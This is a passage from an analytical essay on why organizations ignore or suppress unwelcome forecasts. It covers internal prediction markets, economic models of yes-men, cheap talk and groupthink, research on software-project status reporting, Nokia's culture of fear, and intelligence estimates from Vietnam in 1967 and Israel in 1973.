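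Hanson also argues that companies tolerate some embarrassing measurements because they are standard practice. Cost accounting can expose a bad manager, but every firm does it, so a manager who objected would seem to have something to hide. Because hardly any firms use prediction markets, a manager can refuse one without arousing suspicion, while proposing one suggests that project staff aren't telling the truth through the usual channels. Berg had heard a version of this at Microsoft, where one objection was that needing markets is "a sign of a dysfunctional organization".

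Prediction markets may also threaten people other than project managers. *The promise of prediction markets* (Dye, 2008), a discussion with practitioners from Google and Best Buy, identified the markets' challenge to basic assumptions about expertise and power as a main obstacle. An in-house forecaster could lose standing to a market even if nobody blamed them for the outcome.

### The case that the forecasts were not worth it

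A forecast is worth only as much as it improves decisions. Suppose advertising for the June release costs $100,000 and brings in $200,000 if the software ships on time, but nothing if it doesn't. At a 20% chance of shipping on time, the company should expect to lose $60,000 on the advertising, so a forecast that leads it to cancel is worth $60,000. But the company has to pay for a prediction market before it knows what the market will forecast. If only one market in ten reverses a decision of this size, the average market is worth $6,000. Yagudin and colleagues' figures for the staff time spent on one question range from $1,000 to $40,000, so the staff time alone could cost more than the market is worth.

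Yagudin and colleagues estimate that the time employees spent on Google's markets cost between $50,000 and $15 million in total, with a best guess of $1.5 million. They also doubt that accurate forecasts of sales or deadlines change much. A better sales forecast does not necessarily increase sales, and a company with a late project may take the same steps to catch up whatever the market predicts. Even a real improvement could be too small to notice during a trial.

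The three disagreed about how much to infer from the markets' disappearance. Nuño Sempere argued that if markets were as good as advertised, companies would have kept them and the practice would have spread. Misha Yagudin replied that many good management techniques go unused. Eli Lifland was unsure whether the markets had not been worth running or whether managers had neglected them because they undermined the managers' own value.

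Michael Story, who had worked on the Good Judgment Project, responded to the conclusions of Samotin and colleagues in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*. He thought that blaming bureaucracy and ignorance was self-serving for forecasters. Leaders who were keen on prediction markets often asked his advice, and he nearly always told them not to start one. He put the usual cost at six figures or more. He also thought the contest format favored the wrong questions. Forecasters like questions with a clear answer, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a given date, but a leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea. A system that only answers set questions also misses dangers that nobody thought to ask about.

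Story has an interest too, since he promotes an alternative in which panels of forecasters explain their reasoning. He makes an exception for subjects that people have strong incentives to lie about, which could include the June release, because the manager has promised the date to the board.

Schwarz's 2026 essay in Asterisk extends the argument to public forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting site where he used to work, has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact". In 2021 the betting exchange Kalshi opened weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, but they attracted only about $8,000 each, and Schwarz found no hospital system or health agency that had adopted them. He did see clear demand for forecasts of war risk from users who had money at stake and could act on the odds, such as energy traders and shipping companies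 during the 2026 Iran war.

Anyone could read these public forecasts without a project manager's permission, so fear of exposure doesn't explain well why they were neglected. But public forecasts rarely cover the questions a particular company faces. A hospital that ignored national case numbers might still have wanted a good forecast of its own admissions. In the interview *Behind the scenes*, Schwarz told Clara Collier that writing good questions is one of the main bottlenecks.

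### Testing the explanations

In slides replying to Berg in 2007, Hanson listed eight possible reasons for the lack of interest. He did not check them against cases there, so the table below is a rough attempt to do so.

| Hanson's theory | Where interest should be lowest | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The added accuracy is not worth the time | Where markets improve forecasts least | Microsoft's groups dropped schedule markets, where the gain seemed large |
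| Organizations avoid new methods unless they pride themselves on being new | In traditional organizations | Executives at Google made little use of Gleangen |
| A market implies that the group is doing badly | Where few others use markets | Berg heard this objection at Microsoft |
| Markets threaten existing forecasters | Where an official forecast exists | Microsoft's finance and sales groups saw little need for markets |
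| Firms fear insider-trading law | At companies with publicly traded shares | Google avoided sensitive questions, but the intelligence agencies, which have no shares, also ignored their market |
| Firms fear leaks | Where outsiders might learn the prices | The intelligence market was classified and still had little use |
| Managers want room to shade forecasts for their superiors | Where superiors can see the price | Microsoft had conflicts over schedule markets, but a Google executive welcomed a harsh price |
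| Managers want the same room with their staff and outsiders | Where staff can see the price | Visible prices caught some Microsoft managers without a plan |

The best evidence for the threat theory comes from comparing the types of market at Microsoft. Most of the hostility was toward schedule markets, where Berg thought the forecasts were most accurate and where a manager was responsible for the date. Hanson was struck that a "big win" in scheduling drew so little interest. If cost were the whole explanation, the groups should have valued those markets most. But accurate forecasts aren't always useful, and the low-value theory also fits Berg's remark that managers of late projects had no time for them. It also fits the groups' failure to adopt the markets that threatened nobody.

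The survival of Koch's markets is also easier to explain with the threat theory. They were still running after almost five years, although they improved on experts' forecasts by much less than Google's or Ford's markets did. Nearly all of them concerned outside events, such as commodity prices and elections, for which no Koch manager was responsible. But they may also have survived because a senior manager in strategic planning had started them and valued them partly as training in thinking about probabilities, or because only 58 people were eligible to trade.

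Google's case is harder to explain with the threat theory. Prophit covered goals that managers were responsible for and showed its prices to the whole company, yet it survived for years. It closed after its advocates left, as one would expect if others did not value it enough to take over. Executives' greater interest in rivals fits both theories, because their reputations don't depend on Microsoft's deadlines and they know less about those deadlines than about their own.

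The intelligence case mostly fits the indifference theory. The agencies let the market run for a decade, and the study describes no unwelcome forecast that led anyone to close it. Some analysts and middle managers may have felt threatened, but they did not need to fight a system that their superiors never asked about. The two theories are difficult to separate because a manager who fears a forecasting system and one who finds it useless can both let its funding run out.

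Ford announced in 2011 that it had decided against a Ford-branded bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner, partly because of employees' trading in its feature markets. Those markets were badly calibrated, but Ford had a decision to make about each feature, and that may have mattered more than accuracy in whether the company used them.

These cases suggest that managers were openly hostile to forecasting systems mostly because they felt threatened, but that this explains less of why the systems were abandoned. Most were abandoned because they had no senior sponsor and were not a regular part of any decision. The evidence comes from a handful of organizations, and largely from people who ran or studied the markets. Managers who closed a market out of fear probably wouldn't have told them.

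### The welcome given to machine-learning forecasts

Sempere raised a further problem for the threat theory. Companies have "happily adopted" machine-learning and statistical forecasts of sales, supply chains and much else, and some firms that sell them have reached high valuations. Yagudin and colleagues list products that predict employee turnover and project schedules, which managers are normally expected to forecast themselves. If managers reject accurate forecasts because they fear exposure, they should resist this software too.

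The low-value theory does not have this problem. Once a supplier has built a model, another forecast costs very little and takes almost no staff time. The supplier can also improve the model with data from many clients. With a prediction market, employees have to give their attention to each new question.

Defenders of the threat theory can reply that software forecasts threaten managers less. A manager may be able to decide who sees a software forecast, whereas a market usually shows its price to every trader. When a project fails, a low number from a model does not prove that respected colleagues had doubts, and the manager can say that the model missed something. This reply narrows the theory to forecasts that others can see and the manager cannot control. Hanson's 2007 list already included managers' wish for room to shade forecasts, and Berg reported complaints about visibility and control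 at the same time, so the reply was not invented after the fact.

To test whether cost kept companies from using internal forecasts, researchers could look at what managers do when scheduling software predicts that they will miss a promised date, and whether they let their staff see the prediction. This would be a better test than sales of forecasting software, since a company may buy a program and ignore its unwelcome predictions. AI forecasters make the test easier to run. Schwarz told Collier that the value of prediction markets is falling as chatbots get better at answering the same questions. If cost was the main obstacle, companies should now start forecasting their own deadlines routinely. If managers still refuse those forecasts or keep them private, cost will be a much less convincing explanation.

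## Why do managers turn forecasts away, and why do staff stop offering them?

Software has made many forecasts cheap to produce, but receiving one can still hurt a manager, because if the project fails, the forecast is proof that the manager was warned. Hanson uses this risk to explain why managers resist prediction markets, and a worked example shows that it can matter even to a manager who judges the odds perfectly.

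### A manager who already knows the odds

Suppose a manager knows that a project has a 40% chance of success and has to decide whether to continue or cancel it. In the table, the manager's payoffs stand for pay, promotion and reputation, and the firm's stand for money. A "warning on record" is a contrary forecast that the manager's superiors could find later.

| | Manager, no warning on record | Manager, warning on record | Firm |
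|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, and the project succeeds | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Continue, and the project fails | −4 | −12 | −20 |
| Cancel | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Without a warning on record, continuing is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 to the manager on average. Cancelling is worth −2, so the manager continues. With a warning on record, continuing is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 12 = −3.2, so the manager cancels. The firm is better off with the record, because continuing is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8 to the firm and cancelling is worth 0.

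The manager already knew the odds, so the record added no new information. But it lowered the manager's expected payoff by 3.6, from 1.6 to −2, which gives a manager in this position good reason to hope that nobody asks the engineers.

A record of the warning only partly aligns the manager with the firm. It raises the chance of success below which the manager cancels a project from 14% to 45%, but the firm would want to cancel anything below 67%. The record can also lead the manager to cancel projects the firm should continue. If the firm lost 5 from a failure instead of 20, continuing at a 40% chance of success would be worth 1 to the firm, yet a manager with a warning on record would still cancel. Managers who complain that written doubts stop worthwhile projects may therefore be right in some cases.

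The manager has a motive to suppress forecasts because superiors blame a manager for failure much more after an ignored forecast (−12) than when the manager never asked for one (−4). If the payoff from failure were −12 either way, continuing would be worth −3.2 with or without a record. The manager would then cancel in both cases and lose nothing by asking the engineers.

For this to work, superiors have to notice that the manager never asked. They can easily spot a missing forecast if every project must have one by a set date, but it is harder if managers choose when to ask. A manager can also still ask someone known to be optimistic. Another remedy is to reward cancellation. If the manager received +2 for cancelling instead of −2, cancelling would be better for the manager than continuing, even without a record, and the manager would again have no motive to avoid the forecast.

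### Staff who report what the boss expects

Staff may distort their forecasts even when the manager wants the truth. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced this to the way firms judge work they cannot easily check. In the basic model, as described in the Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men*, a boss employs someone to estimate a quantity. The harder the employee works, the more accurate the estimate. The boss also has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

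Employees who have no idea what the boss thinks should still report honestly, because their best guess at the boss's estimate is then their own best guess at the truth. They start to distort their reports when they have some idea of the boss's view.

Suppose an engineer estimates that the software needs another 12 weeks, but hears through office gossip that the manager expects 4. The engineer's estimates are typically off by 2 weeks, the manager's by about 3.5, and the gossip misses the manager's view by 4. Because the manager may know something useful, the engineer should give the gossip a little weight, which lowers the engineer's best estimate to 11 weeks. But the best prediction of the manager's view is 8 weeks, and an engineer whose bonus depends on agreeing with the manager will report 8.

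(The weights come from squared errors. As evidence about the truth, the engineer's work has a squared error of 4 and the gossip has 12 + 16 = 28, so the engineer's work gets seven-eighths of the weight. As evidence about the manager's view, each has a squared error of 16, so they get equal weight.)

The manager may know that engineers do this but does not know what gossip the engineer heard, and so cannot work back to the original 12 weeks. Even after the best possible correction, the engineer's evidence is typically off by about 4.5 weeks instead of 2.

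Prendergast showed that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its staff honest, even though they then have less reason to work hard. The desire to conform also tends to make decisions more centralized. In this model the employee knowingly misreports, but nobody wants to suppress anything, and the manager would prefer an honest report to a flattering one.

The problem is smaller when the outcome is known soon. A company can wait for the ship date and reward whoever forecast it most accurately. It cannot do this for a failure expected once in a thousand years, where agreement with superiors may be the only test of an engineer's work. Ship dates have the same problem if performance reviews come before the deadline.

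### Vague reports between people who want different things

In Prendergast's model, the employee cares about pay but not about what the manager decides. Real employees often also want a particular decision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines how much a better-informed person can communicate to a decision-maker whose interests differ slightly. Economists call such communication cheap talk when sending a message takes no money or effort and the listener cannot check it.

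Suppose a team lead knows the chance of an on-time release, while the director considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The director chooses a figure to plan on, and the director's loss is the square of the gap between that figure and the true chance. The lead wants the director to plan on a figure somewhat higher than the true chance, perhaps to protect the team's budget. If the lead's bias is 0.1, the lead prefers a figure of 0.3 when the true chance is 0.2. The lead's loss is the square of the gap between the director's figure and the one the lead prefers.

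Because of this conflict, the director cannot trust an exact number from the lead. If the director believed whatever the lead reported, the lead would add 10 points. If the director subtracted 10 points, the lead would add 20. The director can believe only messages vague enough to remove the lead's temptation to exaggerate.

Suppose the lead sends one of two messages, "doubtful" for chances below some boundary x and "promising" for chances above it. The director then plans on the middle of the range indicated, which is x/2 for "doubtful" and (1 + x)/2 for "promising". The lead will keep to the boundary only if the two plans are equally good for the lead when the chance is exactly x. The lead's preferred figure at that point, x + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two plans. Solving for x gives 0.3, or in general ½ − 2b, where b is the lead's bias (here 0.1).

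The director therefore plans on 15% after hearing "doubtful" and on 65% after hearing "promising". A project with a 35% chance is described as "promising", and so is one with a 95% chance. The director's typical error is 18 percentage points, compared with 29 without any message and zero with honest reporting. A third message would be credible only if the bias were below about 0.083. At a bias of 0.25, the boundary between the two messages falls to zero, and the director can learn nothing from any message.

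The lead suffers from this too. On average, the lead's loss is about four times what it would be if the lead could commit to telling the exact truth. But in each case the lead would be tempted to exaggerate, and the director knows it.

In this model, directors can also have a good reason to ignore their staff. A director who disregards a team with a bias of 0.25 is interpreting its messages correctly, but an outsider would find it hard to distinguish this from suppression.

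The result depends on the director being unable to check the team lead's claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. A team lead who can attach failed test results need not rely on the word "doubtful", and a director who knows that such results exist can ask why they are missing. *Noisy talk* shows that, even under the same assumptions about losses and probabilities, a small amount of random error in communication can improve the outcome for almost every level of bias.

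### Denial that nobody plans

The people described so far knew what they believed and chose what to report. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models people who talk themselves out of believing bad news because they enjoy looking forward to success and dread failure. Bénabou showed that this denial spreads through a group when other people's denial makes the truth more painful.

Suppose five colleagues share a venture that they think has an 80% chance of being sound. If all five keep working on it, each gains 10 if it is sound and loses 20 if it is not. Each person's work accounts for a fifth of that gain or loss and also lowers their own payoff by 0.5. Hope or dread adds to or subtracts from each person's payoff 0.3 times the gain or loss they expect. Then clear evidence arrives that the venture is unsound.

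If the other four accept the evidence, they stop work. A fifth person who also accepts it stops and gets zero. If the fifth person explains the evidence away and carries on alone, they lose 0.5 in effort and 4 in damage, and gain 3 from hope. The total is −1.5, so they do better by accepting the evidence.

If the other four explain the evidence away and keep working, the fifth person loses 16 whatever he or she does. Accepting the evidence adds dread of that loss, for a total of −20.8. Joining in the denial adds 4.5 in damage and effort but replaces the dread with a mild hope worth 1.2, for a total of −19.3, so denial is now better. The same five people, with the same evidence, can therefore settle into either shared realism or shared denial, and nobody is lying if they settle into denial.

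(The hope is mild because these people know that they tend to explain bad news away. They can be only 80% sure that the venture is sound, and so expect an average gain of 4.)

The effect reverses when other people's optimism helps. If colleagues who ignore bad news work harder on something that is still worth doing, the truth becomes less painful to face. Shared denial is therefore most likely in ventures that usually pay well but can fail disastrously, and among people who cannot easily leave. Bénabou also showed that denial tends to spread down a hierarchy, with workers adopting their manager's attitude. Workers can lose their jobs if a manager makes overoptimistic investments, but a manager loses little if a worker is too hopeful.

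Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of motivated belief across a whole firm, but there is indirect evidence, including research on the American housing bubble. Mid-level managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a home at the peak than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, and they were slower to sell when prices fell. People who expected a crash would probably not have put their own savings into a home, which suggests that at least some insiders were sincerely optimistic, although it does not show that they got their optimism from one another.

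Denial of this kind differs from the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a recurring fault because it has done no harm so far. It also makes dissent hard to protect once bad news has arrived, because everyone in the group may prefer not to hear it. Bénabou therefore argued that organizations should guarantee dissenters protection before anyone knows what the bad news will be.

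### Silence and deafness in software projects

Researchers who study software projects call reluctance to report bad news the mum effect, and failure to heed it the deaf effect. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) reviews about fifteen earlier studies of misreporting. One example is CONFIRM, a travel reservation system for hotels and rental cars that failed after its backers had spent $125 million. Senior managers claimed to be surprised by the true state of the project and blamed employees for not telling them. Their account may be true, but managers who had ignored warnings might say the same thing.

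The review includes an estimate that 60% of status reports on high-risk projects are biased: 40% are too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. These figures come from a simulation model based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers, not from checking reports against the facts, so they are best read as an informed guess.

Most experiments on the mum effect described an imaginary project in trouble and asked participants whether they would report the problem. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) varied how much damage would follow if the participant kept quiet and how badly people on the project had behaved. Both factors were part of a theory that people first decide whether someone ought to report the problem, then whether they are personally responsible for reporting it. The theory explained a significant share of the differences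 in participants' reluctance to report.

*The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly and confirmed only part of this. Participants who thought someone ought to report the problem again felt more responsible for reporting it, though only inside the organization. Wrongdoing no longer significantly affected how responsible they felt. People who felt more responsible were now more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, whereas in the original study they had been less reluctant. Petter and colleagues suggested that corporate scandals and the laws that followed may have changed people's attitudes.

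Other experiments found that willingness to report a problem depends on whose fault it is, how urgent it is and whether the reporter can shift the blame. *Reporting bad news on software projects*, for example, tested the opportunity to shift blame in the United States and South Korea, to see whether different ideas about saving face mattered. In all of these experiments, participants knew the bad news and decided whether to pass it on, so any silence was deliberate. But they were only imagining what they would do on a hypothetical project. The experiments also don't show whether a manager wanted that silence.

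Surveys of people who work on real projects offer some evidence that misreporting is calculated. According to Keil and colleagues, people were more likely to misreport a project's status if they had higher career ambitions or said self-interest dominated their organization. People who thought their organization followed rules strictly misreported less. These are correlations in self-reported data, and people who misreport may describe their colleagues as selfish to excuse their own behavior.

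Keil and colleagues then studied real projects in an American state government, where an oversight board could stop a project's funding. They chose nine of the 37 projects the board was monitoring and held 118 interviews with 95 people. On some projects they found a cycle of distrust. Project teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and unhelpful, so they reported defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which made the teams more defensive.

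The teams on those projects deliberately misreported, partly because they considered the auditors unfair. A stricter audit would have made the misreporting worse. The study cannot show how common the cycle is, because the researchers picked the projects for variety and found it on only some of them. The oversight board sponsored the research, though the findings do not reflect well on the board.

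Managers can ignore bad news even when they have nothing to protect. In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), participants played a decision-maker who received bad news about a project. They were willing to scale the project back if they considered the news relevant, and whether they did depended on the credibility and gender of the person who reported it. Of the two, only credibility can be a fair reason to discount a forecast. *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009), a dissertation, found that decision-makers were also more likely to ignore bad news if they had an illusion of control or thought the organization was highly political.

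The participants in the role-play had no careers at stake in the imaginary project, so a threat to their position cannot explain much of their failure to listen. Managers can also ignore bad news because they are rushed. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Managers mistakenly prioritise 'good vibes' over 'bad news'* (2016) describes research finding that managers who receive negative news together with positive feelings about a project often lack the time to weigh the two properly and tend to follow the feelings. They judge poorly without intending to silence anyone.

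### Dislike of the messenger

People who deliver bad news have reason to expect that listeners will like them less, even when they did not cause it. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on this. In one preregistered experiment, a random drawing decided whether participants got good or bad news. Big Think's *"Shooting the messenger" is a real condition, explain scientists* describes a drawing in which a research assistant picked a number from a hat and participants could win an extra $2. Participants liked the messenger less after bad news, although the messenger had no control over the result.

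People disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected. Their dislike was also associated with a mistaken belief that the messenger had bad motives. In the last two experiments, John and colleagues varied the messenger's motives separately from the news, and people disliked the messenger less when they knew the messenger meant well.

Participants in these experiments did not set out to discourage future messengers, and most probably did not realize they were being unfair. The experiments measured dislike of a stranger when little was at stake, so they do not show that managers punish engineers. But dislike could easily affect a performance review based on a manager's impressions, and an engineer who contradicts an official forecast delivers the kind of unexpected news that people resent most.

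### Fear at Nokia

The most detailed study of silence between layers of management is about Nokia, which sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007 but only about a third in 2010. For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. They concluded that top managers feared competitors and investors, so they demanded new phones quickly, and that middle managers feared their superiors and each other, so they promised phones they did not expect to deliver.

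Some of the misreporting was deliberate. One middle manager said that "top management was directly lied to" and recalled a supervisor ordering staff to move the data points on a chart to make it look better. A software executive described waiting for another unit to admit a delay so that the executive's own unit could then ask for six more weeks. A manager in a product unit compared bidding for resources to sales work, because the money went to the team that promised the most or the earliest date.

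Other managers described keeping quiet out of fear rather than calculation. One knew that hiding a problem would hurt more later, but kept putting off the conversation the way people put off going to the dentist. Another noticed an absurdly optimistic deadline in a meeting, but their heart raced at the thought of challenging it, and they said nothing. Vuori and Huy asked 27 people whether they had meant the actual emotion when they spoke of fear, and 22 said they had.

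Top managers contributed to the problem by rewarding optimism. A software executive who refused to promise the impossible lost some responsibilities to people who would promise it. One top manager admitted that anyone who was too negative risked their job. Colleagues said that top managers dismissed the views of the few middle managers who were rich or accomplished enough to speak freely.

Yet top managers were also misled, and few understood software well enough to check what they heard. One recalled always hearing in meetings that phones were one or two months from completion, but the phones came out one or two years late. If top managers had known the true dates, they could have started larger repairs to the software. This case is closer to Prendergast's model, in which superiors lose information they would have liked to have. It does not match the worked example, in which the manager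 already knows the odds and only wants to keep them off the record.

Choosing the team with the most optimistic estimate can mislead an organization even if nobody lies. Suppose five equally capable teams honestly estimate a job that will take 12 months, and their estimates are typically off by two months. The shortest estimate will average a little under ten months. If top managers always give the job to the team that offers it, their official forecast will be about two months too early on average.

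Vuori and Huy conducted the interviews between November 2012 and February 2014, after Nokia had lost its lead, so the people they interviewed may have blamed fear because it was more comfortable than admitting incompetence. To guard against this, the researchers asked people at different levels about the same events and compared the answers with internal documents. They also found signs of fear from before the decline, including a 2007 news article about frightened employees joining unions. When they sent a summary to 331 former managers, 34 of the 37 who replied confirmed the main findings, but it is hard to know whether the other 294 agreed.

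The study has no comparison company, so it does not show that fear caused Nokia's decline. Vuori and Huy noted that Steve Jobs also frightened his managers at Apple, and suggested that Apple did better because Jobs was closely involved in the technology and so harder to mislead.

### The case for optimism

Managers sometimes have a better reason to keep gloomy forecasts from their teams, because optimism can make people work harder. Bénabou's model includes this possibility. Suppose each of five people can give up 0.5 in effort to produce 1, which the team shares equally. Each gets back only 0.2 from their own effort, so nobody works if they know the facts. If they all wrongly believe that effort produces ten times as much, they all work, and each ends up with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 0.

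A confident target can also keep staff and customers committed while an organization has no alternative. A top manager at Nokia told Vuori and Huy that he could not publicly admit that Symbian, the company's phone operating system, was inadequate, because its replacement was years away and he was afraid of damaging sales. Staff had to have faith in Symbian too, because "you must believe in the gun you're holding". The Microsoft managers who feared that forecasting a delay would cause one had a similar concern.

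A simple remedy is to keep the target and the forecast separate. The engineers can aim for June while finance plans on a 20% chance of meeting that date. This answers most of the case for optimism in the June example, because the engineers produced the 20% forecast and hiding it from finance does nothing for their morale. Hiding it only lets the company buy advertising it should cancel. A team leader may have good reason to sound optimistic when speaking to the team, but should still give the board the accurate odds.

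Separating forecasts from targets takes some care, because targets influence forecasts. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked some software professionals how many hours a job would take, and others how much of the same job they could complete in a given number of hours. The second group gave much lower estimates of the effort required, apparently because they stayed too close to the number they had been given. A company should therefore ask for the forecast before it announces the target, and preferably ask people who don't know the target management has in mind.

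Leaders who sound confident in public can also mislead their own staff. Nokia's top managers knew the iPhone was a serious threat, but they played it down in public. Vuori and Huy found that this was one reason middle managers felt little urgency about competitors. Many of those middle managers sincerely thought Nokia's phones were better. Leaders who keep a private forecast and a public target have to make sure the people who need the forecast get it.

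The separation also doesn't remove the incentive in the worked example. A manager with a 40% forecast on file still loses 3.6, whether or not the company also has an inspiring target. What the manager loses by cancelling matters more. *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018), a summary of later research by Vuori and Huy, describes how Nokia's board tried to make it easier for top managers to give up a failing strategy. The board set new rules for its discussions with them and had them develop many options instead of defending one. A manager has less to explain when dropping one of several options than when abandoning the only plan.

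## What happened to intelligence estimates that contradicted the official view?

Companies rarely publish records of the internal forecasts they rejected. Intelligence agencies are no more open, but inquiries, courts and historians often get to read their files after a war. The four cases below come from Vietnam in 1967, Israel in 1973 and 2023, and the United States before its invasion of Iraq. In each case, the official estimate was badly wrong and an insider had said so, but the warnings failed for different reasons.

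### Vietnam, 1967: a count with a ceiling

By 1967 the US military command in Saigon, under General William Westmoreland, had been reporting heavy enemy losses for years. It predicted that the Communist side would soon lose fighters faster than it could replace them. That claim depended on the order of battle, the running count of the enemy's forces. The command was responsible for this count, which stood at 292,000 in May 1967.

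CIA analysts thought the command's estimate of enemy strength was far too low. Harold Ford's history for the agency, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, traces the gap mostly to irregulars such as guerrillas and part-time village defense forces. The command put them at 100,000 to 120,000, a figure that had barely changed since a rough guess in early 1962. Captured documents suggested 250,000 to 300,000. Sam Adams, the analyst who had studied the question most closely, estimated total enemy strength at 600,000.

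Ford found that many of Adams's colleagues agreed with much of his case, although Adams later described himself as a lone voice. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the command's own count, agreed too. He told George Allen of the CIA that he personally shared the agency's estimate of 500,000 but that "our hands are tied", because the command had to stay within 300,000.

The ceiling on estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam was political. In August 1967 Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, cabled Washington that including two kinds of self-defense force would raise the total from about 299,000 to between 420,000 and 431,000. He expected reporters to draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the higher figure, so he wanted the next national estimate to leave those forces out.

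Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, was responsible for that estimate and wanted a figure everyone would agree to. In September he sent his assistant for Vietnam, George Carver, to negotiate in Saigon. Carver reported that the officers there would accept nothing above 298,000 and were stonewalling, "obviously under orders". According to Allen, Robert Komer, a senior civilian on Westmoreland's staff, told Carver over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point". Carver gave way after three days of argument.

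The two sides settled the count by changing what it covered. They agreed on 249,000 for the enemy's forces, listed 85,000 political organizers separately, and gave no number for the self-defense forces and other part-time groups. The final estimate, in November, was even lower.

| Date | Estimate | Enemy strength |
|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | National estimate | 285,000 to 305,000 |
| December 1966 | Adams | 600,000 |
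| May 1967 | US command | 292,000 |
| May 1967 | CIA, in a reply to the State Department | About 500,000, perhaps more |
| September 1967 | Saigon agreement | 249,000, plus 85,000 political organizers |
| November 1967 | National estimate (regulars and guerrillas only) | 188,000 to 208,000 |
| May 1968 | US command | 280,000 to 330,000 |
| May 1968 | CIA | 450,000 to 600,000 |

Officials reached agreement on the November estimate by leaving part of the enemy's organization out of the count of its military force. A reader who compared it with the previous national estimate would think the enemy had lost almost 100,000 fighters in 16 months. The November text explained that its categories had changed and acknowledged that the enemy's whole organization was "considerably greater" than the figure for its military force. But those caveats were deep in the document, while the low numbers were in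 the conclusions at the front.

The command had substantive arguments: part-time villagers are not soldiers, intelligence about them was thin, and combining them with regular troops could also mislead. R. Jack Smith, who headed analysis at the CIA, defended the compromise because the evidence for the higher figure was "spongy". Listing the irregulars separately, with a wide range, would have met all these objections. Abrams's cable shows that the command could estimate the size of the self-defense forces when it wanted to.

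Accounts differ on whether Helms ordered Carver to give in. Adams and Komer said he did, Carver denied it, and Helms said in 1992 that he had no memory of sending such an order. He added that Carver already knew his view that "it didn't mean a damn what particular figures were agreed to". Helms was also fighting the military and the White House over whether bombing North Vietnam was working, and his biographer thought he did not want a second fight. The man who gave up the contrary estimate therefore did so partly as a trade, and he had no stake in the lower number.

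In September 1967 Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, asked the CIA for a list of only positive developments in the Vietnam War. Richard Helms, the CIA director, sent one with a note protesting that it did not give a true picture of the war. Rostow removed the note before giving the list to President Johnson.

### Why the Tet offensive is a disputed test

On 30 January 1968, during the Tet new year holiday, Communist forces began attacking Saigon and 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals. They suffered crippling losses, but the shock to American opinion helped end Johnson's presidency. Ford thinks the scale of the offensive vindicated the higher count. Carver concluded instead that the enemy's failure to follow up showed the agreed figures had been "essentially in the right ball park".

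The offensive could not settle the matter, because it did not measure the enemy's total strength. The command estimated that 77,000 fighters took part, and an enemy of either 200,000 or 600,000 could have sent that many. The command's casualty figures are harder to reconcile with its estimate of the attackers. It reported 38,600 enemy dead, which at the usual ratio of 1.5 wounded for each death implies 96,500 casualties, well over the number of attackers. At least one of those figures had to be wrong, but it may have been the body count.

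Better evidence comes from who did the fighting and what the officers later said. Two weeks into the offensive, Carver himself suspected that many of the attackers in the cities came from the self-defense groups that the command had written out of the count. Hawkins and his former superior, General Joseph McChristian, testified in the 1980s, when Westmoreland sued the broadcaster CBS, that the ceiling had been artificial. Daniel Graham, the colonel who had defended the command's figure against Carver, admitted to Allen that "of course" he had not believed it. (Graham told Congress something different in 1975, that every estimate had been too high.)

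These admissions show that the official figure was not an honest estimate, but they don't show that Adams was right. The CIA's own estimating office never accepted his highest numbers, and the two sides still disagreed widely in May 1968. Ford, who had worked on Vietnam at the CIA, judged the agency's count "considerably more accurate". The historian Edwin Moïse recommends his own book as the best summary of the dispute, while conceding that he can hardly be unbiased.

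The CIA also discounted one of its own forecasts before the Tet offensive. On 8 December 1967, a small group at its Saigon station, led by Bob Layton, warned that the enemy was preparing an all-out offensive that would probably decide the future direction of the war. Carver forwarded the warning to Rostow but wrote in a cover note that it was not the agency's considered view and rested on questionable assumptions. Most Vietnam analysts at headquarters agreed with Carver. They expected Hanoi to continue a long war of attrition because an all-out attack seemed irrational.

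No political ceiling applied to the station's warning. Headquarters read it, disagreed and passed it on. That was close to a reasoned rejection, though Carver's reasons were vague. The station was right about the offensive, and Johnson and Rostow later quoted its warning in their books as evidence that they had seen Tet coming.

### Israel, 1973: a theory held by experts

In 1973 Israel's military intelligence directorate was responsible for forecasting whether Egypt and Syria would attack, and the government had no competing national estimate. The directorate assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could reach Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This theory became known as "the concept". On 5 October, the day before both countries attacked, the directorate's chief, Eli Zeira, told the general staff that the chances of war were "lower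 than low", according to The Times of Israel.

Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence branch of Southern Command, argued in memos of 1 and 3 October that the large Egyptian exercise beside the Suez Canal might be cover for a real crossing. His superior did not send the memos to headquarters, which had already concluded that the Egyptians were only training. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, examined the episode after the war.

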